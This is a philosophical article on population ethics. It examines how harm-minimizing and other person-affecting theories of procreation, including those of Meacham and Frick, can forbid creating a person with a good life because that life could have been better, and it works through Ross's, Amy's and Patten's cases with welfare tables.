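# The Problem of Improvable Life Avoidance for Person-Affecting Views of Procreation

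## How a good life can be forbidden because it could have been better

The problem of improvable life avoidance arises in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about how many people will exist, who they will be and how well their lives will go. It affects theories that explain the ethics of creating people in terms of whom an act harms. Some of these theories forbid creating a person with a good life merely because the same person could have had a better one, even when the better life would be terrible for someone else.

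The theories start from two common opinions. Most people think it would be wrong for a couple to conceive a child they know would live in unrelieved agony, but few think a couple do wrong by not conceiving a child who would be happy. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry, the view that, other things equal, it is wrong to create a miserable person but permissible not to create a happy one. "Other things equal" sets aside any effect on people who exist whatever the agent chooses. Some philosophers prefer to state the asymmetry in terms of reasons. *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick 2014) defends it as the view that we have a strong moral reason against creating a life that will not be worth living, but no moral reason to create a life just because it would be worth living.

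Each person in the cases below has a well-being level, a number for how good their whole life is for them. A life above 0 is worth living, a life below 0 is not, and a dash (—) means the person never exists. This notation assumes that different people's lives can be compared on a single scale with a real zero. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2026) admit in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* that this is a strong assumption, though a standard one in the field.

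### The explanation by harm

People who think that misery counts against creating someone, but that happiness does not count in favour, usually explain that the miserable person would exist to complain, whereas a happy person who was never created would not. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, imagines a button that would create a woman called Eve, who would enjoy 60 years of happiness without any suffering, without making anyone else better or worse off. If nobody presses it, there is no Eve to object, and Pummer denies that there are "ghostly" complaints. This is a person-affecting view, on which the rightness of an act depends on how it affects particular people, not on the total amount of well-being. Derek Parfit (2017) stated one such principle, the Narrow Deontic Principle, on which an act cannot be wrong if it would be worse for no one.

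To turn the answer into a theory, we have to say what counts as harm. A person suffers a comparative harm if she exists with a lower level of well-being than she would have had under another available option. She suffers an existential harm if her life is not worth living and she would never have existed under another available option. Neither kind of harm requires the agent to inflict anything. In Campbell and Kaczmarek's example, a child drowns although a bystander could easily have rescued her. The child suffers a comparative harm whether or not we say that the bystander harmed her.

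Existential harm is the more contested notion, because some philosophers doubt that a life can be worse *for someone* than never existing. Joe Horton suggests that one can instead treat a bad life that the agent could have avoided creating as a separate ground for complaint, and leave open whether non-existence would have been better for anybody. Thornley (2023) examines Horton's theory in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*.

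The simplest theory built on these ideas is harm minimization: an option is permissible only if no other option does less total harm. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, sets out the calculation. For each person who exists under an option, take the largest amount by which that person could have been better off had the agent chosen differently, counting non-existence as 0, and then add up the amounts. In symbols, the total harm of an option x is

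H(x) = Σ (bᵢ − wᵢ(x)),

where wᵢ(x) is person i's level under x, bᵢ is the highest level i reaches under any available option (with non-existence as 0), and the sum runs only over people who exist under x.

That last restriction produces the asymmetry. Creating someone at −10 does 10 units of harm and not creating them does none, so creating them is wrong. Creating someone at 10 does no harm, and neither does not creating them, because the sum excludes harm to people who never exist. A further attraction of harm minimization, as Michael McDermott (2019) points out in *Harms and objections*, is that it is a complete theory that covers every choice, whereas the asymmetry alone covers only the choice between creating someone and not.

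### Bob or Carl

A complete theory can be wrong in more places, though. Campbell and Kaczmarek give this choice between two different children:

| | Bob | Carl | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | — | 0 |
| Option 2 | — | 10 | 0 |

Many people think the agent ought to have Carl, but harm minimization does not support this. If the agent has Bob, Bob's life is worth living and could not have been better, since he would otherwise not exist. Carl has no complaint, because in that case he never exists. If the agent were instead choosing whether to give Bob a life at welfare level 1 or level 10, choosing level 1 would do him 9 units of harm, and the theory would forbid it.

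This is the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and a choice between creating one person and creating a different person is a non-identity choice. Philosophers disagree about how damaging the problem is. Parfit's No Difference View holds that it should not matter whether the better-off child is the same child, and McDermott replies that this has less intuitive support than the asymmetry itself. Thomas reports a counterexample from David Boonin that lends some support to McDermott's view. Suppose the life at 1 is a good life for a horse, with modest well-being, and the life at 10 is a human's. Creating the horse does not seem objectionable, or at least not in the way that giving the horse less than it could have had would be. Defenders of harm-based theories can also add to their theory a reason other than harm why it is wrong to create the worse-off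 of two possible children. Campbell and Kaczmarek allow for this addition and choose cases in which it makes no difference.

### Amy, who could have been better off

With a single possible child the theory does much better. Thornley reproduces the following choice from Horton, who calls it Case 10:

| | Amy | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | — | 0 |
| Option 2 | 1 | 99 |
| Option 3 | 100 | 0 |

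Amy's life at 1 is improvable, meaning that it would have gone better for her under another available option. Harm minimization forbids giving her this life and permits the other two options. That seems right. Nobody has to create Amy, but anyone who creates her and could give her a wonderful life without sacrifice should not give her one barely worth living. The agent cannot justify doing so by pointing out that her life is still worth living and that they might have had no child.

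If options 1 and 2 were the only ones, both would be permissible. Adding option 3 makes option 2 wrong. This is the right result in Amy's case, so we can't object to a theory just because it allows an extra option to make a permissible act wrong.

Horton draws a stronger lesson, rejecting the plausible principle that if one act is permissible, and a second act is worse for no one and violates no moral constraint, then the second act is permissible too. Having no child is permissible, and creating Amy at 1 is worse for no one than having no child, yet creating Amy at 1 is wrong. Thornley accepts that the case is evidence against the principle but warns against relying too heavily on this result. Even if the principle is false, a verdict it would have ruled out in another case can still be absurd.

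### Ross's case

The other case that matters here comes from Jacob Ross, who also coined the term "improvable life". Ross (2015), in *Rethinking the person-affecting principle*, was writing about a view of Larry Temkin's, on which one outcome can be better than another only if someone fares better in it. Later writers have used Ross's case against harm minimization. In Campbell and Kaczmarek's version Anne exists whatever happens, and Bob may or may not:

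| | Anne | Bob | Harm to Anne | Harm to Bob | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | — | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Option 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 990 | 990 |
| Option 3 | −2000 | 1000 | 2010 | 0 | 2010 |

Anne's best level is 10, so she falls 9 short in option 1 and 2010 short in option 3. Bob's best level is 1000, so he falls 990 short in option 2. In option 1 he does not exist, so he cannot be harmed. Option 1 has the smallest total harm, 9, so harm minimization requires choosing it, which means leaving Anne at 1 and not creating Bob.

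This is very hard to believe. Option 3 is clearly impermissible, since it gives Bob a splendid life only by giving Anne a horrendous one. Of the other two, option 2 gives Anne a much better life and gives Bob a good one. Yet the theory rejects option 2 because Bob would have had a better life in option 3, even though no one may choose option 3.

The result also doesn't depend on how much Bob misses out on. If his 1000 is replaced with 20, the totals become 9, 10 and 2010, and Option 1 is still the only permissible one. Bob could gain those ten points only if Anne's life were wrecked, yet that possible gain is enough to make his decent life wrong to create. Thomas reaches the same conclusion with milder numbers (10 for one person alone, 20 each for two people, or −200 and 100), which give totals of 10, 80 and 220.

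Thomas also shows that harm minimization's verdict on all three options conflicts with its verdicts on pairs of them. If only options 1 and 2 from the table above are available, the theory requires option 2, which does no harm because nothing better is available for Bob. If only options 2 and 3 are available, it again requires option 2, which does less harm (990 against 2010). Yet when all three are available, the theory forbids option 2. In voting theory, a candidate who beats every other head to head is called a Condorcet winner, and Thomas finds it compelling that an agent ought to choose such an option when there is one.

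The verdict has two separate faults. One is that the theory leaves Bob out of existence to spare him a life that is good but improvable. Horton calls the complaint behind this a "backfiring objection". If Bob existed at welfare level 10, he might protest that he could have been at 1000. Campbell and Kaczmarek reply that the only way to meet his protest without doing even greater harm to someone else would have been not to create him, and they doubt that he wants this. They turn this reply into a principle, Improvable Life Acceptance. Roughly, suppose that one of two options gives a person a good life, the other leaves that person uncreated, and the second is not required. Then adding further options that make the good life improvable should not make it obligatory to leave the person uncreated.

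The other fault is that Anne ends up at 1 when she could have been at 10, and nobody is better off for it. Philosophers say that option 2 dominates option 1. Option 1 can't be justified by equality either, because Anne and Bob are equally well off in option 2.

If Anne is also at 10 in option 1, the total harms become 0, 990 and 2010, and the theory still requires the agent to leave Bob out, although Anne no longer loses anything by it. The fault about Bob can therefore occur without the fault about Anne, but under harm minimization the reverse is impossible. When an option is better for everyone who would exist anyway and adds only people with good lives, any extra harm that counts against it must fall on the added people, and that harm can only consist in their lives being improvable.

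### Why Amy's complaint succeeds and Bob's does not

Harm minimization forbids creating Amy at 1 or Bob at 10 because their lives, though good, could have been better. The cases differ in what else the agent may do. The agent may create Amy at 100, which would remove her complaint without making anyone else worse off, or may decline to create her. But Bob can have a better life only if the agent puts Anne at −2000, which is itself impermissible. The only permissible way to avoid wronging Bob is therefore not to create him.

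Saying that a person with a good life who owes their existence to the agent's choice suffers no real harm by falling short of a better one would remove Bob's 990 units of harm and favor option 2. But it would also remove Amy's 99 and make it permissible to create her at 1. Campbell and Kaczmarek resist this repair on the grounds that the shortfall matters morally whether or not it counts as harm. A theory needs to count the shortfall in Amy's case and somehow discount it in Bob's. McDermott and Horton have each built a theory on which Bob has no reasonable objection to option 2.

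### What the name covers

The problem of improvable life avoidance, in Ross's complaint as Campbell and Kaczmarek quote it, is about having reason to prefer that a given person not exist rather than exist with an improvable life. Some descriptions apply the name to the choice between Bob at welfare level 1 and Carl at level 10, where a theory fails to prefer the better-off of two different children. That is the non-identity problem, and the name doesn't fit it because neither child has an improvable life. Thomas uses the name for Ross's case and discusses non-identity under another heading. McDermott also separates the two problems, and thinks the one about improvable lives is the more serious objection to harm minimization.

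Thornley credits the original problem to Ross but applies the name slightly more broadly, to a case of Horton's. In that case, the agent can create Amy alone at welfare level 1, Amy and Bobby at 1 each, or Bobby alone at 100. Harm minimization forbids creating both children, because Bobby would have 99 less than he could have had. Giving Bobby the better life is permissible here, but it would mean not creating Amy. The central case remains Ross's, in which the better life is impermissible.

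The two problems are still connected, because solving one can make the other worse. Johann Frick approaches the choice between Bob and Carl using reasons that apply only if the agent creates a child at all. Christopher Meacham, as Thomas describes his approach, treats Carl as Bob's counterpart and measures harm between counterparts. Creating Bob at 1 rather than Carl at 10 then counts as a harm of 9 to Bob, so harm minimization forbids it, which is the verdict many people wanted.

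Suppose the child at 1000 in option 3 of Ross's case is Carl instead of Bob. If the theory doesn't use counterparts, Bob's life at 10 is not improvable, because he exists in no other option. The total harms in the three options are then 9, 0 and 2010, so harm minimization correctly requires option 2. But if Carl counts as Bob's counterpart, Bob's life again counts as 990 worse than it could have been. The totals return to 9, 990 and 2010, and the theory requires the agent to keep Anne at 1 and not create Bob.

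## Meacham: treating different possible children as the same child

Parfit admitted in *Reasons and Persons* that he had failed to find a theory that solves the non-identity problem, resolves the mere addition paradox, and avoids two conclusions he thought unacceptable. The better known is the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that some huge population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham (2012) argues that a person-affecting theory can meet all of these requirements.

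Meacham's theory has two parts. The first is harm minimization, where harm is how far a person's well-being falls below their peak well-being, the highest level they reach under any available option. The second, which sets the theory apart, is a rule about who counts as the same person across options.

### Why pair people who are not identical?

Parfit's example is a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child now. She is too young to look after it well, so the child has a hard life, though one worth living. If she waited until she was 21, her child would have a much better start. Meacham gives the case these numbers:

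| | Girl | Child born now | Child born later | Harm without pairing | Harm with pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a child now | 10 | 5 | — | 0 | 5 |
| Has a child later | 10 | — | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The child born later would be a different person, so neither option harms anyone under ordinary harm minimization, which permits both. Yet Parfit observed that our instinctive objection is that having the child now will probably be worse for her child. He thought this can't be the right explanation, because no child ends up worse off. Meacham takes the instinct at face value. He asks why we object in these terms if moral judgment strictly tracks identity.

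Meacham uses David Lewis's counterpart theory to make sense of treating different possible children as the same child. On this theory, "Bob could have been a plumber" is true if some possible person who resembles Bob in the relevant ways, called a counterpart of Bob, is a plumber. The relevant resemblances depend on the conversation. The later child may count as a counterpart of the earlier one when someone says that the girl's child would be better off if she waited, but not when a philosopher insists that nobody could have had different origins.

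Meacham does not want the wrongness of the girl's decision to depend on the conversation in which it is discussed, so he proposes one kind of counterpart relation for all moral judgments. It should fit our ordinary sense of who is who and give plausible verdicts when combined with the right moral theory, so we have to judge the pairing rule and harm minimization together. He concedes that if these pairings are not what we ordinarily mean by "the same person", a critic could call the result merely "person-affecting-ish".

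### The four conditions

For each option, the rule assigns the people who exist under it to counterparts under each alternative. Meacham calls the relation saturating if it meets four conditions:

1. **One-to-one.** Nobody has two counterparts under the same alternative, and no two people share a counterpart.
2. **Match before the choice.** Anyone who already exists has a counterpart exactly like them up to the moment of choice. In ordinary cases this is simply the same person.
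3. **Saturation.** As many people as possible have counterparts.
4. **Least harm.** No other assignment that meets the first three conditions would give the option a lower total harm.

In Parfit's case, the second condition pairs the girl with herself, which leaves one child on each side, and saturation pairs those two. The child born now has a peak of 10 and falls 5 short of it, so the theory requires the girl to wait. *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* calls this kind of gap between two different children a "non-identity shortfall" and cites Meacham in a note as someone who treats it as a form of harm.

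The least-harm condition matters when people can be paired in more than one way. Suppose an agent can create one person at 10, or two people at 10 and 5. Pairing the person at 5 with the lone person at 10 would add 5 units of harm to the second option. The condition pairs the two people at 10 instead, and the theory permits both options. Koehler (2021), in *Critical summary of Meacham's "Person-affecting views and saturating counterpart relations"*, finds this condition somewhat ad hoc. Meacham includes it mainly because the other three conditions can allow more than one pairing, and he doesn't want the verdict to depend on an arbitrary choice between them.

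Saturation pairs future individuals no matter how little they have in common. If horses matter morally, Boonin's horse is a counterpart of the human child whom the agent could have created instead, so creating the horse is wrong. Thomas suggests that a subtler relation might pair two possible humans but not a human and a horse. Meacham accepts that extra matching conditions might improve his rule but expects them to make no difference in most cases.

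The pairing also gives him a firmer answer to the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose the choice is between ten people at 100 and any number of different people at 1. Ordinary harm minimization permits both. With the pairing, ten members of the larger population have counterparts at 100, so creating that population does 990 units of harm and is wrong.

### Asymmetric Creation

Meacham credits the hardest case for his theory to James Patten. The agent can create nobody, or one of two pairs of people:

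| | Levels of the people created | Harm if the pairs are different people and we don't match them | Harm on Meacham's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | — | 0 | 0 |
| Option 2 | 5 and 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Option 3 | 6 and 9 | 0 | 1 |

The least harmful assignment matches the person at 5 with the person at 6, and the person at 10 with the person at 9. The worse-off person then falls 1 short of a peak of 6 under option 2, and the better-off person falls 1 short of a peak of 10 under option 3. (If they were matched the other way round, there would be 4 units of harm under either option.) Creating nobody does no harm, so Meacham's theory requires it.

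If the four are different people and we leave them unmatched, each has the best life they could have had. Harm minimization then permits all three options, which seems right.

The device that solves the non-identity problem also extends improvable life avoidance to people whose lives are not improvable. In Ross's case, Bob could truthfully complain that he would have been at 1000 under another option, but the person at 5 here has no such complaint because they would never have existed under option 3. The theory forbids creating them because someone else would have been at 6.

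The same result follows with gaps smaller than a whole unit, as when the agent can create a pair at 5 and 10 or a pair at 5.01 and 9.99. It can also follow when creating nobody harms someone. Suppose Anne exists regardless, at 10 if the agent creates either of the original pairs and at 9.5 otherwise. Creating nobody now does half a unit of harm and creating either pair still does 1, so the theory requires the agent to make Anne worse off to avoid creating two people with good lives.

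The pairing can also hide a real loss. Harney (2023), in *The Interpersonal Comparative View of Welfare*, objects that comparisons between non-identical people erase the difference between harming a particular person and one person merely being worse off than another. Harney mainly targets similar views held by Caspar Hare and Ralf Bader, but the objection also applies to Meacham. To put one of Harney's examples into numbers, suppose an agent can create Sam at 10 and Tess at 5, or Sam at 5 and Una at 10. Sam, the only person who exists in both options, does worse in the second, so ordinary harm minimization requires the first. Meacham's least-harm condition matches Sam at 5 with Tess at 5, and Una at 10 with Sam at 10, so Sam's loss is not counted and both options are permissible.

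We could add a condition that matches Sam with himself. But saturation would then require matching Tess with Una, which would add 5 units of harm to the first option and exactly balance Sam's loss in the second. Sam's loss would count for no more than the difference in welfare between Tess and Una, only one of whom could ever exist.

### Is the intuition a mistake about irrelevant alternatives?

Meacham grants that his verdict in Asymmetric Creation may look odd. He thinks people who reject it are tacitly relying on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding a third option should not change how the first two compare. Applied to permissibility, the principle has two parts. If two options are both permissible in one choice, then in every choice that contains them they are both permissible or both wrong. If one is permissible and the other wrong in one choice, the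 wrong one is wrong in every choice that contains them both. Creating either pair is permissible when the only alternative is to create nobody, so people relying on the principle may infer that both must be permissible when all three options are available.

Amy's case already gives us a reason to distrust this inference, because the option of creating her at 100 makes it wrong to create her at 1. Meacham's main argument against the principle comes from the mere addition paradox:

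| | First ten people | Another ten people | Harm when all three options are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 10 each | — | 0 |
| Option 2 | 10 each | 5 each | 40 |
| Option 3 | 9 each | 9 each | 10 |

Many people judge that options 1 and 2 are both permissible if they are the only two, since option 2 merely adds people with good lives. Between options 2 and 3, only option 3 seems permissible, because the same number of people are better off on average. Between options 1 and 3, only option 1 seems permissible. When all three are available, the principle implies that none of them is permissible. Option 2 is wrong because it is wrong in a choice between options 2 and 3. Option 1 is permissible if and only if option 2 is, so it is wrong too. Option 3 is wrong because it is wrong in a choice between options 1 and 3.

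Meacham's theory gives all three judgments about pairs but requires option 1 when all three options are available, which violates the principle. He counts this as a strength, since any theory that keeps the three judgments and always leaves the agent a permissible option must violate the principle in some case. He also describes a way to keep the principle, taken from Melinda Roberts, which is to include the agent's available options in the description of each outcome. The same outcome then never appears in two different choices, so the principle can't be violated, but only because it no longer rules anything out. Meacham sets this approach aside for the sake of argument.

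I think his argument succeeds against the principle, at least for anyone who shares the three judgments. (Some philosophers would sooner give up one of them.) To show that the same lesson applies to choices about creating pairs, he offers a companion case, Dominant Creation:

| | Levels of the people created | Harm on Meacham's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | — | 0 |
| Option 2 | 5 and 10 | 15 |
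| Option 3 | 10 and 20 | 0 |

Here the theory permits creating nobody or creating the pair at 10 and 20. It forbids creating the pair at 5 and 10, although that would be permissible if the only alternative were to create nobody. Most people who want a solution to the non-identity problem will welcome this verdict. Meacham argues that they can't then object when an extra option has the same sort of effect in Asymmetric Creation.

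But in Dominant Creation, the theory forbids one pair because of another that it permits. An agent who wants to create two people can create the pair at 10 and 20 instead. In Asymmetric Creation, by contrast, the theory forbids each pair only because of the other, which it also forbids. If creating nobody were not an option, the two pairs would tie at 1 unit of harm each, and the theory would permit either.

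The objection also doesn't require the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Thomas finds a weaker principle compelling: if an option would be permissible in a straight choice against each of the others, it should be permissible when they are all available. In Dominant Creation, this principle doesn't imply that creating the pair at 5 and 10 is permissible, because that would be wrong in a straight choice against creating the pair at 10 and 20. In the mere addition paradox, it implies only that option 1 is permissible, and Meacham's theory selects that option. But in Asymmetric Creation, it implies that all three options are permissible, and Meacham's theory forbids two of them. Someone can therefore accept all of Meacham's objections to the independence of irrelevant alternatives and still think his theory's verdict in Asymmetric Creation is wrong.

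His theory also violates the weaker principle in Ross's case. Whether or not the child at 1000 is Bob, the theory forbids giving Anne and the child 10 each, although that option beats each of the others in a pairwise comparison. According to Thomas, unpublished work by Tatjana Višak emphasises this problem for Meacham's version of harm minimization.

### How far the problem spreads

Michelle Hutchinson, in a comment that Koehler includes in the summary, points out that the structure of Patten's case could be common. Almost any happy future could have been somewhat more or less equal. If the agent could also prevent future people from existing, each of these futures involves some harm compared with the others, while an empty future involves none. It would then almost never be permissible to create future people, however happy they would be. Koehler had already objected that the theory can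 favour extinction because some future lives would be miserable, but Hutchinson's objection applies even if none would be.

The arithmetic supports her claim. On Meacham's theory, if creating nobody does no harm, creating people is permissible only if it also does no harm. Suppose we rank the people in two possible populations of the same size from worst off to best off. Creating the first population does no harm compared with creating the second only if the first is at least as well off at every rank. If the two have the same total well-being but distribute it differently, creating either one does harm compared with creating the other.

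In an online reply, Meacham presents the objection as a choice between three futures: one with three people at welfare levels 1, 2 and 3, one with three people at 2 each, and one with nobody. He agrees that the empty future comes out as obligatory, since each populated future involves 1 unit of harm. But he doubts that counterparts cause the problem, because ordinary identity gives the same totals if the same three people would exist in both populated futures.

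That is correct for his example, but the condition matters because policies that distribute well-being differently over generations would also change who is born. If the two futures contain entirely different people, ordinary harm minimization implies that neither involves harm, and so permits all three options. Meacham's pairing of people across futures removes this reason for permitting all three.

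It is less clear how far the objection applies to ordinary procreation. In his 2012 paper, Meacham responds to the worry about miserable lives by noting that a decision not to have a child also has wider effects, which leave some people worse off than their counterparts. New people will still be born if a couple stays childless, so the couple's choice may well do as much harm as having a child would. The objection is strongest when an agent could bring about a future with no new people.

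One response would be to stop pairing people who don't yet exist, even with themselves. All three futures in Meacham's example then become permissible. But as Meacham points out, it also becomes permissible to give a child a life barely worth living when the agent could have given the same child a great life without making anyone worse off. The theory would no longer give the right verdict in Amy's case, which is one of the best reasons for counting shortfalls in good lives at all.

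Koehler's summary also includes a reply on Meacham's behalf, which is to deny that anyone ever really faces three options at once. An agent decides whether to do one thing, and perhaps later whether to do another. If every real choice has only two options, Asymmetric Creation never arises, and neither do violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The drawback is that Meacham's answer to the mere addition paradox depends on what his theory requires when all three options are available. It is also hard to believe that a government choosing among three policies faces only a series of yes-or-no questions.

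## Frick: reasons that apply only if a child is created

Meacham favours the better-off of two possible children by treating them as the same child. Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, treats them as distinct. He argues that our reasons to make a person's life go well are conditional on that person's existence, much as the reason to keep a promise is conditional on having made it. He first developed this theory in the opening chapter of his 2014 dissertation.

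Frick opposes the view that well-being is something to promote. On that view, if we have reason to make existing people happier, we also have reason to create happy people, since both add well-being to the world. Frick observes that hardly anyone thinks this way about other values. For example, we ought to treat one another justly, but we have no reason to create extra people so that they can treat one another justly too. Many philosophers who reject total utilitarianism, the theory that we should produce the greatest possible sum of well-being, have tried to restrict whose well-being counts, for instance to people who already exist. Frick thinks they should instead have questioned whether well-being is something to promote.

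Frick argues that well-being matters because people matter. A person matters because of properties she has, such as being able to act for reasons and choose her own ends. Someone who never exists has no properties. So when an agent declines to create a happy person, the missing happiness does not matter morally, and the agent had no reason to bring it about.

Promises show the same pattern. Someone who promises to walk a neighbour's dog acquires a reason to walk it. Knowing that one will be unable to walk the dog is a reason not to make the promise, but being able to walk it is no reason to make the promise. Frick finds the pattern in prudence as well. Lacking a working oxygen mask is a reason not to climb Mount Everest, but owning one is no reason to climb it.

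### One requirement, two ways to comply

Frick's Threshold Requirement applies this pattern to procreation. An agent has a moral reason to see to it that, if they create a person, that person's life is worth living. The reason takes wide scope, meaning it covers the whole if-then statement, so the agent can comply either by giving the child a life worth living or by having no child. A narrow-scope reason would apply only if the agent created the child, so it could not explain why someone who never has a miserable child had a reason not to have one.

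A wide-scope reason is not directly a reason to do either thing. Frick therefore adds two rules, building on work by Patricia Greenspan, for cases where an agent has reason to make it true that if p, then q.

- If the agent can no longer avoid p, the agent has a reason to bring about q.
- If the agent cannot bring about q, the agent has a reason to avoid p.

Under the first rule, parents who have a child have a reason to give that child a life worth living. Under the second, a couple has a reason not to create a child who would have a disease so severe that nobody could make the child's life worth living. Neither rule gives anyone a reason to create a happy child, and this is how Frick derives both halves of the procreation asymmetry.

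### Does this explain the asymmetry?

Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, argue that Frick's theory relies on a further, unexplained asymmetry. The couple who decide not to have a miserable child had a reason for their decision, so a reason that concerns a particular person can hold even if that person never exists. Frick can reply that this reason concerns a possible future in which the child exists and suffers. But a happy child also exists in one of the futures open to its parents, so Frick would still need to explain why a child's misery counts against a future while a child's happiness does not count in favour of one.

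Frick partly anticipates this problem. He concedes that a standard which can only count against creating someone is itself asymmetrical, and that appealing to it alone would beg the question. He offers his argument about people and their properties as independent support, but if Bykvist and Campbell are right, that argument assumes what it was meant to establish.

They also deny that the wide-scope reason helps. The Threshold Requirement and the two rules produce no reason to create a happy child, but such a reason might come from somewhere else. Also, a couple who have a happy child comply with the requirement just as fully as a couple who have none. Both couples have done something they had a strong moral reason to do, which is not what people who accept the asymmetry had in mind. Aaron (2022) rejects the analogies with promising and similar cases and denies that the asymmetry follows from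 the idea that we benefit people for their own sake.

Richard Yetter Chappell finds the comparison with promises disrespectful to people. Breaking a promise is bad, but keeping one is only neutral. If people are like promises, Chappell objects, a person's existence can make things worse but never better. Frick has a partial reply, because he denies that valuing something always means wanting more of it. We love and respect particular people, and it makes no sense to "promote" one of them. This seems right about love and respect, but it does not settle whether a happy life is also worth wanting before anyone exists to live it.

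These objections are about where the conditional reasons come from. Someone who accepts the asymmetry on intuition alone could still use Frick's requirements, and would then need to know what they imply about improvable lives.

### Comparing one good life with another

The Threshold Requirement does not object to giving a child a life barely worth living when the same child could have had a wonderful one. Frick therefore adds two requirements that compare good lives:

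- **Maximization Requirement.** If an agent can create X at either of two levels above 0, the agent has a reason to choose the higher level rather than the lower, if the agent is to create X at all.
- **Selection Requirement.** If an agent can create Y at one level above 0 or a different person, X, at a lower level above 0, the agent has a reason to create Y rather than X, if the agent is to create a new person at all.

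Frick calls these reasons "merely contrastive", meaning that they favour one option over another without favouring it over everything else. In the choice between Bob at 1 and Carl at 10, the Selection Requirement favours Carl. In a choice between Carl and nobody, it favours neither option. Reasons to benefit existing people are not merely contrastive. An agent who can give a small benefit to one existing person or a large benefit to another has a reason to prefer the large one, but would also have had a reason to give either benefit if it had been the only one on offer.

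Frick holds that a parent who meets the Threshold and Maximization Requirements does not wrong their child, even if they breach the Selection Requirement by having Bob instead of Carl. He accepts that this takes him beyond narrow person-affecting principles such as Parfit's. He also mentions that the reason to prefer Carl may be weaker than the reason to give a single child the better of two lives, because in Carl's case there is no victim.

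Frick's argument for the Selection Requirement is weaker than the requirement itself. If we create someone, he says, we have reason to want their life to go as well as possible, and to regret it if the life is mediocre, even when nobody could have made it better. Creating Carl brings the world closer to what we would have reason to want. But critics point out that nearly any child's life will fall short of some better life, whereas if we have no child, there is nobody to feel regret for. If the agent should choose the option with less to regret, it would be better to have no child than a very happy one. To avoid this, Frick has to say that we may compare these regrets only between options in which the agent creates someone. That restriction fits his requirement, but the appeal to regret does not explain it.

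### Bob at 50, or at 60 at Anne's expense

The difference between a contrastive reason and a wide-scope one matters when a better life is available only at a terrible price. Suppose Anne already exists:

| | Anne | Bob | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 100 | — | 0 |
| Option 2 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Option 3 | 0 | 60 | 100 |

Option 3 gives Bob an extra 10 but leaves Anne 100 worse off, so we can assume that it is wrong. As in Ross's case, Bob's life is improvable only by a wrong act, and harm minimization requires option 1.

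One could easily read Frick's theory as implying the same thing. He holds that wide-scope conditionals are the right way to express reasons of this general kind, so we might model the Maximization Requirement on the Threshold Requirement and say that the agent has a reason to ensure that, if Bob exists, he has the best life available to him. Option 1 meets this requirement because Bob does not exist. Option 3 meets it too, but is wrong on Anne's account. Option 2 breaches it, and nothing outweighs the breach, since the theory recognises no reason to create Bob just because he would be happy. The agent should therefore have no child. A requirement of the form "if you create, create the best-off" has this result whatever the numbers.

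The inference doesn't follow from Frick's actual wording. The Maximization Requirement gives the agent a reason to choose option 3 over option 2, but Frick allows that other considerations can outweigh such reasons, and Anne's loss surely does so here. The requirement gives no reason to choose between options 1 and 2, and both satisfy the Threshold Requirement, so nothing Frick has said counts against having Bob at 50.

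Now suppose the child at 60 is Carl. Bob's life is no longer improvable, and ordinary harm minimization permits both option 1 and option 2. But a wide-scope version of the Selection Requirement, on which any child the agent creates must be the best-off child available, rules out option 2 again. Like Meacham's pairing, it would extend the problem to a child who could not have been better off. Frick's own version avoids this too, because he derives the requirement from a general principle that applies only when all else is equal, and all else is not equal if Carl's existence makes Anne worse off by 100.

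The contrastive version also handles the earlier cases well. Nothing outweighs the reason to create Amy at 100 rather than at 1, so creating her at 1 is wrong, but having no child is still permissible. In Ross's case, Anne's gain favours option 2 over option 1, and her loss in option 3 outweighs Bob's gain. Unlike harm minimization, the theory can count Amy's shortfall while discounting Bob's.

Frick's requirements give reasons for choosing between pairs of options, so we need a further rule to determine which acts are wrong when there are three. The verdicts above assume that a reason to choose option 3 over option 2 gives no support to option 1. This assumption is natural, but Frick's main examples do not test it, because in them the better life is easy to provide and requires no sacrifice. He also cannot defend it by saying that a third option never matters, because in the second chapter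 of his dissertation he rejects a version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

### Counting only the lives an agent may provide

Someone who prefers the wide-scope form could amend it so that only permissible improvements count. If the agent creates Bob, Bob must have the best life the agent may give him. In the test case that life is at 50, so option 2 complies, and it also complies if the child at 60 is Carl. The agent could permissibly have given Amy a life at 100, so creating her at 1 still breaches the requirement. Joe Horton's theory contains a related idea. As Thornley explains it, Amy cannot reasonably object to being at 99 instead of 100 if raising her to 100 would require creating someone else at −500.

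The amendment gives the wrong result when a sacrifice is optional. Suppose Anne, Bob's prospective mother, could raise him from 50 to 60 by giving up 30 of her own 100 points. She may do this but doesn't have to. Bob's life at 60 is then permissibly available, so option 2 breaches the amended requirement, and Anne must either make the sacrifice or have no child. To avoid this, we should count a better life only if Anne would have to provide it when choosing between only those two lives. But that means comparing the lives in pairs, as Frick's contrastive wording does.

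### Letting Bob's happiness permit his creation

The other repair keeps the reason against option 2 but lets Bob's happiness defeat it. It depends on a distinction between requiring reasons, which can make an act obligatory, and permitting reasons, which can only keep an act from being wrong. In Pummer's example, you can stop a boulder from crushing a stranger only by putting your legs in its path and losing them. The stranger's life gives you a strong requiring reason to do so. The loss of your legs gives you a permitting reason to refuse, so you may do either. If the rescue would only muddy your shoes, the permitting reason would be too weak and you would have to help.

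Pummer also supplies the kind of rule that Frick's theory needs. An act is wrong if and only if the requiring reasons favour some alternative overall and the permitting reasons for the act are too weak to defeat them, so one such alternative is enough to make the act wrong. Suppose an agent can save nobody, save Albert at great personal sacrifice, or save both Albert and Betty at the same sacrifice. The agent may save nobody, but saving Albert alone is wrong because the requiring reasons favour saving both, which involves no further sacrifice. Amy's case has the same structure.

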